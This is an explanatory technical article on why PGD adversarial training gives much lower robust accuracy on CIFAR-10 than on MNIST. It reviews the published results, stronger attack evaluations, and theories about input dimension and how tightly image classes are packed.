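# Why adversarial training with PGD gives much lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST

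## The two results and how they were measured

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are collections of small labelled images that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is greyscale and measures 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries. Each image measures 32 × 32 pixels and has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers.

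In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and three colleagues at MIT used the same method to train neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to withstand tampered input. Their MNIST network still classified 89.3% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% correctly, although the attacker could change each pixel value only about a tenth as much.

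### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limit is necessary because an attacker could otherwise swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Researchers call the limit the perturbation budget, write it as ε, and state it in a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change.

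The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all pixel values, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts 100 pixel values by 0.1 each, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 1. Turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) has a size of 1 in both norms. A small ℓ∞ limit therefore rules out conspicuous dots but allows faint changes to every pixel at once.

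Mądry and colleagues set the attacker's budgets in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits how far each pixel value can change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the CIFAR-10 budget is 8 and the MNIST budget is about 76. Both budgets are well below 0.5. Mądry and colleagues note that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square and so defeat every classifier.

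### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to minimize the average loss over the training images. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to 100%, about 0.1 when it is 90%, and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

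Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ any change to the image within the budget, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that most increases the network's loss on each image. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If a network brought this average worst-case loss close to zero over the whole data distribution, it would be guaranteed to resist every permitted change on all but a tiny share of images.

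Computing the inner maximum exactly is far too expensive to do for every image during training. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating one update:

new x = Π [ x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) ]

The gradient has one entry per pixel value, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every value by the same step size, α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it.

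For an MNIST pixel with an original value of 0.10, the budget of 0.3 would allow values from −0.20 to 0.40, but pixel values cannot fall below 0, so the permitted range is 0 to 0.40. Suppose that partway through the attack the pixel is at 0.395 and its gradient is +0.02. The sign is +1, so a step of 0.01 moves the pixel to 0.405, and the projection returns it to 0.40. If the gradient were −0.02, the pixel would move to 0.385 and the projection would leave it unchanged. PGD does this to all 784 pixels at once, then computes a new gradient at the altered image and repeats the process.

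An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε. It works well only if the loss is roughly linear across the whole permitted range. PGD takes several smaller steps, so it can follow the loss where it curves. Mądry and colleagues also started PGD at a random point within that range, so that repeated runs, called restarts, could climb towards different maxima.

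Training runs the attack on every batch of images, then updates the weights as usual on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, motivates this method. It says that if the loss is smooth enough, the gradient at the attacker's best point gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In their experiments, however, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets.

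They also checked whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks. For five test images from each dataset, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The end points were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture matters because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

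### The networks and their accuracies

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Its training attack took 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, a deep design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and made its layers ten times wider than in the original. They also randomly cropped and flipped the training images. The training attack took 7 steps of 2/255. In both cases the steps total more than the budget, so PGD could move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.

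Without adversarial training, networks of the same design scored 99.2% on unaltered MNIST images and 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. FGSM alone reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4%, and PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.5%.

The next table gives the accuracies after adversarial training. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on this one. The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces cross-entropy with the difference between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. Where a row gives two step counts, the first is for MNIST.

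| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 40 / 7 steps | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 100 / 20 steps | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| White-box PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| White-box PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| White-box PGD towards a chosen wrong class, 40 steps | 92.7% | – |
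| White-box PGD on the CW loss, 40 / 30 steps | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| The same, high-confidence version | 93.9% | – |
| FGSM, transferred from a second robust copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a second robust copy, 40 / 7 steps | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD, transferred from a second robust copy, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 95.7% | – |
| CW loss, transferred from a second robust copy, 40 / 30 steps | 97.0% | 78.7% |
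| The same, high-confidence version | 96.4% | – |
| FGSM, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | – | 85.6% |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | – | 86.0% |
| FGSM, transferred from a different architecture | 95.4% | – |
| PGD, transferred from a different architecture | 96.4% | – |
| High-confidence CW loss, transferred from a different architecture | 95.7% | – |

The two headline figures come from attacks with different numbers of gradient steps. On MNIST, the attacker had 20 restarts of 100 steps each, or 2,000 steps per image. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had one run of 20 steps because, according to Mądry and colleagues, other settings did not reduce accuracy significantly further. With a single run on each dataset, accuracy was 91.8% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, so the imbalance, if anything, makes the gap look smaller. The gap also remains when the attacker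 cannot see the model's weights. Under the most damaging transfer attack, accuracy was 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

Network size affected accuracy on both datasets but did not account for the difference between them. The narrower CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy. Widening its layers tenfold raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. On MNIST, the smallest networks, starting from two filters in the first layer and four in the second, could learn to classify ordinary digits, but some assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. A modest convolutional network was enough to exceed 89% robust accuracy on MNIST.

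Mądry and colleagues also varied the budget at test time. Accuracy was equal or higher at smaller budgets. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply just beyond 0.3, whereas the CIFAR-10 network's declined smoothly past 8/255. So the 89.3%, which was measured at a budget of 0.3, would be a poor guide to accuracy at 0.35.

### Clean errors and errors due to the attack

Robust accuracy does not distinguish images the network misclassifies before the attack from those it misclassifies only afterward.

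On MNIST, the network misclassified 1.2% of unaltered test images, and the attack lowered accuracy by a further 9.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, and the attack lowered accuracy by a further 41.5 points. The attack therefore caused errors on about one in ten of the MNIST images that the network had classified correctly, and on nearly half of those in CIFAR-10.

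Robust accuracy is 43.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Most of this gap, 32 points, arises because the attack lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-10. The other 11.5 points are a difference in clean accuracy. About 4 of them reflect the fact that photographs are harder to classify than digits, since ordinary training reaches 99.2% on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10. The remaining 7.5 appear because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 on MNIST. The ordinary difficulty of classifying photographs therefore explains less than a tenth of the gap in robust accuracy.

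### The budgets as straight-line distances

Someone might suspect that the comparison of budgets is misleading, since a CIFAR-10 attacker has almost four times as many values to alter. The ℓ2 norm takes that into account. The largest permitted change moves every pixel value by the full ε. This is always possible, because with a budget below 0.5 every value has room to move that far either up or down. If an image has d pixel values, the change has length

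√(d · ε²) = ε√d

The largest L2 norm a perturbation can have is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 for MNIST and 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's extra pixel values reduce the MNIST attacker's advantage from a factor of 9.6 to a factor of 4.8. By this measure too, the dataset with the smaller budget has the lower robust accuracy.

The figure of 8.4 is how far an attacker can move an image under the ℓ∞ rule, but the MNIST network does not resist every change of that length. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget, it failed to find adversarial examples on MNIST even at 4.5, where the changes were large enough to alter which digit a person would see. The final version of their paper concluded that PGD had greatly overstated the network's ℓ2 robustness, probably because filters in its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which hid the gradient. An attack that used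 only the network's decisions showed that it was much less robust than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained network. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) found the network highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes and to changes confined to a few pixels, and not much better a defence than converting each image to pure black and white.

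### Whether PGD flattered the two networks

That failure raises the possibility that the 89.3% is also too high. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. If PGD had also failed to find adversarial examples on MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, the gap between the datasets might have been an artefact of measurement.

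The MIT group released a robust network for each dataset and invited other researchers to attack it. The group trained these networks with the published method, though their scores differ slightly from those in the paper. On the *mnist challenge* (2017) leaderboard, the first strong entry was PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Over almost four years, new attacks lowered this to 88.00%, reached in August 2021, and the organisers stopped accepting submissions the following May. The *cifar10 challenge* (2017) leaderboard opened at 47.04% under 20-step PGD. In August 2018, PGD with ten restarts lowered this to 45.21%, and a different attack lowered it to 44.71%.

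Gowal, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used much more computation to measure robust accuracy in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). They ran a carefully tuned PGD on the MNIST network with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts per image, which lowered its robust accuracy to 88.21%. They also built a variant, MultiTargeted, that aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, because ordinary PGD can move towards a wrong class that looks promising from its starting point but that no permitted change can reach. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD. When they counted an image as lost if any of their attacks succeeded, robust accuracy was 88.18% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10.

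AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test, gives almost the same answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand for each new network. Two of its parts are improved forms of PGD that choose their own step sizes. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all. On the released networks they measured the following:

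| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| PGD variant, aimed at each wrong class | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| Smallest-change attack | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| All four together (AutoAttack) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

Random search is the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST and clearly the weakest on CIFAR-10, which suggests that gradients guide attacks less well on the MNIST network. Gowal and colleagues had reached a similar view by comparing gradients at many points around the same test images. They found that the CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly there, while the MNIST network did not. When the loss surface is uneven, an attack can easily stop at a minor local maximum, which would explain why restarts helped so much on MNIST in the original experiments.

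Yet AutoAttack lowered the first published scores only slightly, by 1.1 points for the released MNIST network and 3.0 for the CIFAR-10 network. This widened the gap between them from 42.6 points to 44.5. For comparison, 13 of the 49 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested lost more than ten points. The gap is much the same when attackers can query the networks but cannot see their weights. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports that a query-based method called SignHunter left the MNIST network at 91.47% and the CIFAR-10 network at 47.16%.

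No finite list of attacks can prove that the released MNIST network is about 88% robust, but there is firmer evidence that such high ℓ∞ robustness is possible on MNIST. Croce and Hein also tested an MNIST network built so that its robustness could be proved mathematically. Its verified robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so an undiscovered attack could lower that figure by at most 0.64 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 score reflects the training methods of 2017 as well as the dataset. The fourteen highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, all exceed 65% robust accuracy at the budget used for that score.

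### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five explanations for the gap.

- A CIFAR-10 image has almost four times as many pixel values as an MNIST image, and small changes to many values can add up to a large change in a network's output.
- MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can undo most of an attack by pushing each pixel back towards the nearer extreme.
- Robust classification may need many more examples than ordinary classification, in which case 50,000 photographs could be too few even though 60,000 digits are enough.
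- The classes of CIFAR-10 are more varied and easier to confuse, since cats and dogs come in many poses and settings and share most of their features.
- The two budgets may not be equally demanding, because 8/255 could be a harsher limit for CIFAR-10 than 0.3 is for MNIST once one allows for how far apart the classes lie.

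## Input dimension as the cause

If the effects of many small changes add up, the same ℓ∞ budget should do more damage to a CIFAR-10 classifier than to an MNIST classifier, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an MNIST image has 784.

Support for this explanation comes from an argument about linear models, a calculation about untrained neural networks, and a theorem that applies to every classifier.

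### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used such a model to show why many tiny changes can have a large effect. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the attacker's change, the output becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker raises the output most by adding ε to each pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each one with a negative weight. Each change raises the output by ε times the size of the weight. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the output rises by εmn.

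For a fixed budget, the possible rise in output grows with n. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.02 and the budget is 0.03. The output can then rise by 0.47 for an image with 784 values and by 1.84 for one with 3,072. Random noise of the same size has little effect, because about half of the changes lower the output and cancel the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which is linear up to its final step, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after they shifted each pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction. They also trained neural networks on digits with random noise added, but the single-step attack FGSM still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test images. Training on FGSM examples instead reduced the error rate under attack to 17.9%.

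Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. They also pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that resists attack. Their argument therefore applies to the networks that training tends to produce and does not limit how robust a classifier could be.

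### Why the effect grows as √d

The linear argument assumes that weights keep the same average size as images get larger. In practice, designers start with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) calculates how much of the effect remains with these smaller weights.

For a small ℓ∞ budget, an attack raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Consider a single neuron connected to all d pixel values. Before training, its weights are random numbers with a variance of 1/d, a choice that keeps the neuron's output on about the same scale however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. If the neuron's output stands in for the loss, the gradient's entries are the weights themselves,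 and their absolute values add up to about

d × 1/√d = √d

So the damage grows with the square root of the input dimension and not, as in the linear argument, with the dimension itself.

In deep networks, too, the mean squared gradient at each pixel value is proportional to 1/d, whatever the network's depth or width. The gradient at one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Wider layers create more paths but have smaller initial weights, and the two effects cancel.

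Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for fully connected and convolutional networks with standard initial weights and ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The proof does not cover residual networks, such as the one Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. It also applies only before training, while the weights are still random, so experiments are needed to show what happens afterwards.

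A network's design can weaken the effect. Average pooling, which shrinks an image inside the network by averaging neighbouring values, uses smaller weights than the proof assumes. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank the image in other ways, but by less than the theory predicted.

### A theorem about every classifier

A third argument applies to any classifier, not only neural networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each class. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues asked how many images of a class must be close to the edge of its region, wherever that edge lies.

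Take a class c whose region fills no more than half of the cube. (With ten classes, at most one can fill more.) Pick a random image from the class. The probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that an attacker can change its label with an ℓ2 budget of ε, is at least

1 − U_c · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent here follows *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a slip in the original statement of the theorem.

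The proof considers the set of points outside the region of class c, which fills at least half of the cube. In high dimensions, nearly every point is close to a set that large. The points more than ε away from it therefore have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), and an image of class c is safe only if it is one of them.

U_c is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U_c would be 1, its lowest possible value. If it were spread evenly over half of the cube, U_c would be 2. The share of the class's images that fall in the sliver is at most U_c times the sliver's volume.

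The number of pixel values, n, does not appear in the formula, but it matters because opposite corners of the cube are √n apart, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the cube as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrote the bound in terms of the mean squared change per pixel value, γ = ε²/n, which turns the exponent into −πnγ. If U_c stayed below a fixed number as n grew, almost every image would eventually have an adversarial example, however small γ was.

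That condition is very hard to meet. The largest change that the standard CIFAR-10 budget permits has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. For an ℓ2 budget of that size, the bound guarantees something only if U_c is below about 146,000. In 3,072 dimensions, shortening a cube's sides slightly greatly reduces its volume. If a class's pixel values all lay between 0.005 and 0.995, the class would fit inside a cube with sides of 0.99 and a volume of 0.99^3072. Its U_c would be at least about 26 trillion, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

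The theorem is even weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, which produced the 89.3% and 45.8%. The formula is the same, but ε is now the maximum change to each pixel value. At the MNIST budget of 0.3, the amount subtracted is 0.40 times U_c, so the guarantee disappears once U_c reaches 2.5. At the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the amount subtracted is 5.06 times U_c, so the bound is negative even for a class spread evenly over the cube.

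Shafahi and colleagues found a tighter version for classes that occupy a very small share of the cube, as can happen with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In general, though, a better proof could not remove the weakness. For example, a classifier could split the cube by whether one pixel is above 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its answer only if that pixel is within 0.031 of the threshold, which is true of about 6% of images spread evenly over the cube. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 always succeeds, because it can change that one pixel as much as necessary.

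### What these arguments predict for MNIST and CIFAR-10

By the √d rule, a given ℓ∞ budget should be about twice as damaging on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values (√d ≈ 55) and MNIST images have 784 (√d = 28). But the standard MNIST budget is 9.6 times as large. The longest permitted change, ε√d, is therefore 4.8 times as long on MNIST. The rule predicts that an attack will raise the loss by the same factor more on MNIST, so it wrongly ranks MNIST as the more vulnerable dataset.

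The original linear argument doesn't explain the gap either. If damage grew in direct proportion to the number of input values, CIFAR-10's larger images would multiply it by 3.9, but the predicted damage would still be 2.4 times greater on MNIST because of its larger perturbation budget. For the √d rule to cancel the difference in budgets, CIFAR-10 images would have to measure about 155 × 155 pixels instead of 32 × 32.

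If the two datasets had similar values of U_c, the cube theorem would also wrongly suggest that MNIST is less robust, because MNIST's larger ε leaves a smaller safe sliver. Shafahi and colleagues held that the values differ. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST are strongly correlated, which packs the digits into a small part of the cube and makes U_c large. They argued that CIFAR-10 images are more spread out, which would give them a smaller U_c and less protection. On this account, the distribution of the images explains the difference in robustness, and the number of pixel values is incidental.

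These calculations do not rule out every effect of dimension. Training might change a network's gradients less successfully when there are more inputs. Researchers have tested this by resizing images without changing their content.

### Enlarging and padding images

The most direct comparison uses MNIST digits enlarged to have about as many input values as CIFAR-10 images. Shafahi and colleagues replaced each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, which turned a 28 × 28 digit into a 56 × 56 one with 3,136 values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Both datasets have ten classes. If input dimension explained the gap in robust accuracy, the enlarged digits should have been about as easy to attack as the CIFAR-10 images.

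They were far harder to attack, both with and without adversarial training. The curve for adversarially trained digits may overstate their robustness. Shafahi and colleagues used gradient-based attacks and measured their size in the ℓ2 norm, and Mądry and colleagues found that PGD with an ℓ2 budget greatly overstated the robustness of their own MNIST network. But the ordinarily trained networks, which had no adversarial training to distort their gradients, showed the same ordering.

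Enlargement did make ordinarily trained MNIST networks easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues proved, however, that it leaves the robustness limit unchanged once the budget grows with the image. The proof compares classifiers of the two sizes:

- Anyone with a classifier for large digits can use it on small ones by enlarging them first. When each pixel becomes a b × b block, an attacker's change of ℓ2 length ε becomes a change of length bε.
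- Anyone with a classifier for small digits can use it on large ones by averaging each block back to one pixel. A change of length bε to the large digit then becomes a change of length ε at most.

When MNIST digits are enlarged by copying pixels, a robust classifier at either size can be converted into an equally robust classifier at the other. For the ℓ∞ norm, the budget does not need rescaling, because neither copying pixels nor averaging them can increase the largest change to a single value. The best possible robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is therefore the same for 28 × 28 digits as for enlarged ones.

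Adversarially trained networks came close to this ideal. They withstood ℓ2 changes about twice as large at 56 × 56 pixels as at 28 × 28, and the size doubled again at 112 × 112. So the extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks came from how they learned, and adversarial training largely removed it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on CIFAR-10, copying pixels to enlarge the images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256. This raised the input dimension from 3,072 to as much as 196,608. At each size, they trained convolutional networks with PGD at a range of perturbation budgets. They kept the number of parameters the same across sizes and dilated the filters to cover the same part of the image.

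With little or no adversarial training, the gradient's ℓ1 norm on test images grew as √d, as it does before training, and the networks became more vulnerable. As the training budget increased, this growth slowed and then disappeared. Clean accuracy at a given training budget did not depend on image size. With enough adversarial training, the same loss of accuracy gave the same robustness at every size, as if the photographs had never been enlarged from 32 × 32.

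The attacks in this experiment were very weak, at 0.08% of the pixel range, compared with 3.1% for the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The growth with image size had almost vanished at a training budget of about 0.01%, and clean accuracy began to fall at about the same budget. Standard adversarial training probably removes the growth too, because its budget is roughly 300 times larger, but the experiment did not test budgets that large.

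On training images, the gradients became independent of image size even without adversarial training, while on test images they kept growing as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that, away from the training data, networks tend to revert to the properties of their random starting weights.

Adding a border to an image clearly shows how unused dimensions can help an attacker. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, surrounded MNIST digits with grey pixels of value 0.5. A border three pixels wide increases the image from 784 values to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two digits. They trained a small convolutional network with standard training, repeated the experiment 30 times, and found that wider borders made the network easier to fool with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. As the border widened, the size of the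 ℓ2 perturbation an attacker needed fell at first and then levelled off. They found the same pattern for ℓ∞ attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images.

The border is the same grey in every training image, so a weight on a border pixel adds the same amount to the output each time. Nothing in ordinary training makes these weights small, so an attacker can change the output through them by changing the border. Haldar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer networks after ordinary training. In their model, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero as the number of pixel values grows beyond the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary.

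Again, the border cannot affect the robustness limit, because a classifier that crops it off is exactly as robust as on the original digits. Haldar and colleagues did not test adversarial training, but they expected it to remove this weakness, because the attacked training images vary in every pixel, including the border. They added that covering so many directions would probably take more training images.

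### Photographs at several resolutions

Copied pixels and grey borders add no information to an image, but a real photograph at higher resolution shows finer detail, which a network may use and an attacker may exploit. Haldar and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way to tell dogs from churches became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as the resolution of the photographs increased from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 and then 320 × 320 pixels.

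Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, which also included adversarial training, and reported the results in June 2026. They used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. The researchers shrank every picture to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels.

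At each resolution they trained four kinds of network with each of four options: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or a program that removes noise from the input. This gave 192 networks in all. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool it, and recorded the mean squared distortion sufficient to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution. For scale, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a mean squared distortion of 984 millionths.

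| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

Adversarial training produced the most robust network in eleven of the twelve cases, and JPEG compression did better in the other, ResynthDB at 400 × 400. Even so, the distortion needed to fool the best network fell with each increase in resolution.

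The fall in mean squared distortion from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 images lies between two predictions. If the networks had behaved like the adversarially trained ones on enlarged MNIST, the distortion would have stayed the same. If they had followed the √d rule, the ℓ2 length of the necessary change would have stayed the same, and the mean squared distortion would have fallen 39-fold, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The results are closest to the √d rule on ResynthDB, where the clues to an image's origin may be faint.

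Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a different kind of adversarial training from the experiments in which it removed the effect of image size, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Mądry and colleagues trained with a fixed budget, so the network had to stay correct across the whole permitted range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget to 1,000, which exceeds the diagonal of the cube even for a 400 × 400 image, so the budget had no effect. They ran the attack for up to 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped it as soon as the network made a mistake.

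The attacked images in their training therefore lay just beyond the network's current boundary, however far away that was, so the network was not trained to withstand a change of a particular size. The training attack may also have been weaker at high resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, then 200 steps could cover a distance of at most 2. Spread evenly over the picture, that is a change of 0.018 per value at 64 × 64 but only 0.003 at 400 × 400. This difference could explain some of the fall in the table.

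Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a more favourable result for large images in an experiment with a fixed budget. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 larger ones, with about 80,000 photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, and shrank the photographs to several smaller sizes. At a given strength of PGD training, vulnerability still rose with resolution. But for the same clean accuracy, networks trained on the full-size photographs were more robust than those trained on the shrunken ones. The attacks were again tiny, so neither this experiment nor the one by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shows how resolution affects PGD training at a budget like 8/255.

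### Trained networks and the robustness limit

The fall in the table applies to the networks that training produced, and a better classifier may have been possible. A robust network for 64 × 64 photographs could be used at 256 × 256 by first averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared distortion, so the combined classifier would be at least as hard to fool as the small network. This is exact if the small photographs are block averages of the large ones, and it should be roughly true of the interpolation that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used. The combined classifier would also have the small network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower. Higher resolution can therefore make training less successful even though an equally robust classifier exists.

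The cube theorem would conflict with this only if images were spread thinly enough for it to apply. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines the opposite case, in which each class occupies a tiny part of the space of possible images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal call such classes concentrated, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them localised.

Pal and colleagues proved that robust classification requires localisation. If a classifier has an error rate of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of length ε, with the images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, then at least one class must have at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images inside a set of volume at most C · e^(−nε), where n is the input dimension and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside its class's region, and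 in many dimensions trimming a layer of thickness ε from a region removes almost all of its volume.

Localisation is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues added a condition about separation. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its images in its own small set, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of other classes' sets. (This γ is unrelated to the mean squared change above.) Then there is a classifier with an error rate under attack of at most δ + γ. It assigns every point within ε of a class's set to that class, with separate treatment for points where these enlarged sets overlap.

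One of their examples shows why the earlier theorem does not rule out robust classification of such data. On the surface of a sphere, they packed one class around a single point, with a density that rises without limit towards it, and spread the other class evenly over everything farther away. The unlimited density makes U_c infinite, so the corresponding bound of Shafahi and colleagues for spheres guarantees nothing. A single flat cut separates the two classes robustly. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to find one by training.

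Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real image classes are localised. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated its volume. This method needs more images than there are values in each image, so they used sizes from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 and created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. For the VegSeed dataset, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from about 0.45 at 32 × 32 to about 0.05 at 96 × 96. The volume is the product of thousands of these side lengths, so it is extremely small. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

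With classes packed this tightly, the cube theorem guarantees nothing. For it to guarantee anything at these sizes, πγ would have to be of the same order as a measure of localisation that ranged from about 0.7 to 3 for individual classes. The distortions that fooled the networks gave πγ values of about 0.002 or less. The box volumes are rough estimates because of the altered copies, but an error large enough to close that gap seems very unlikely.

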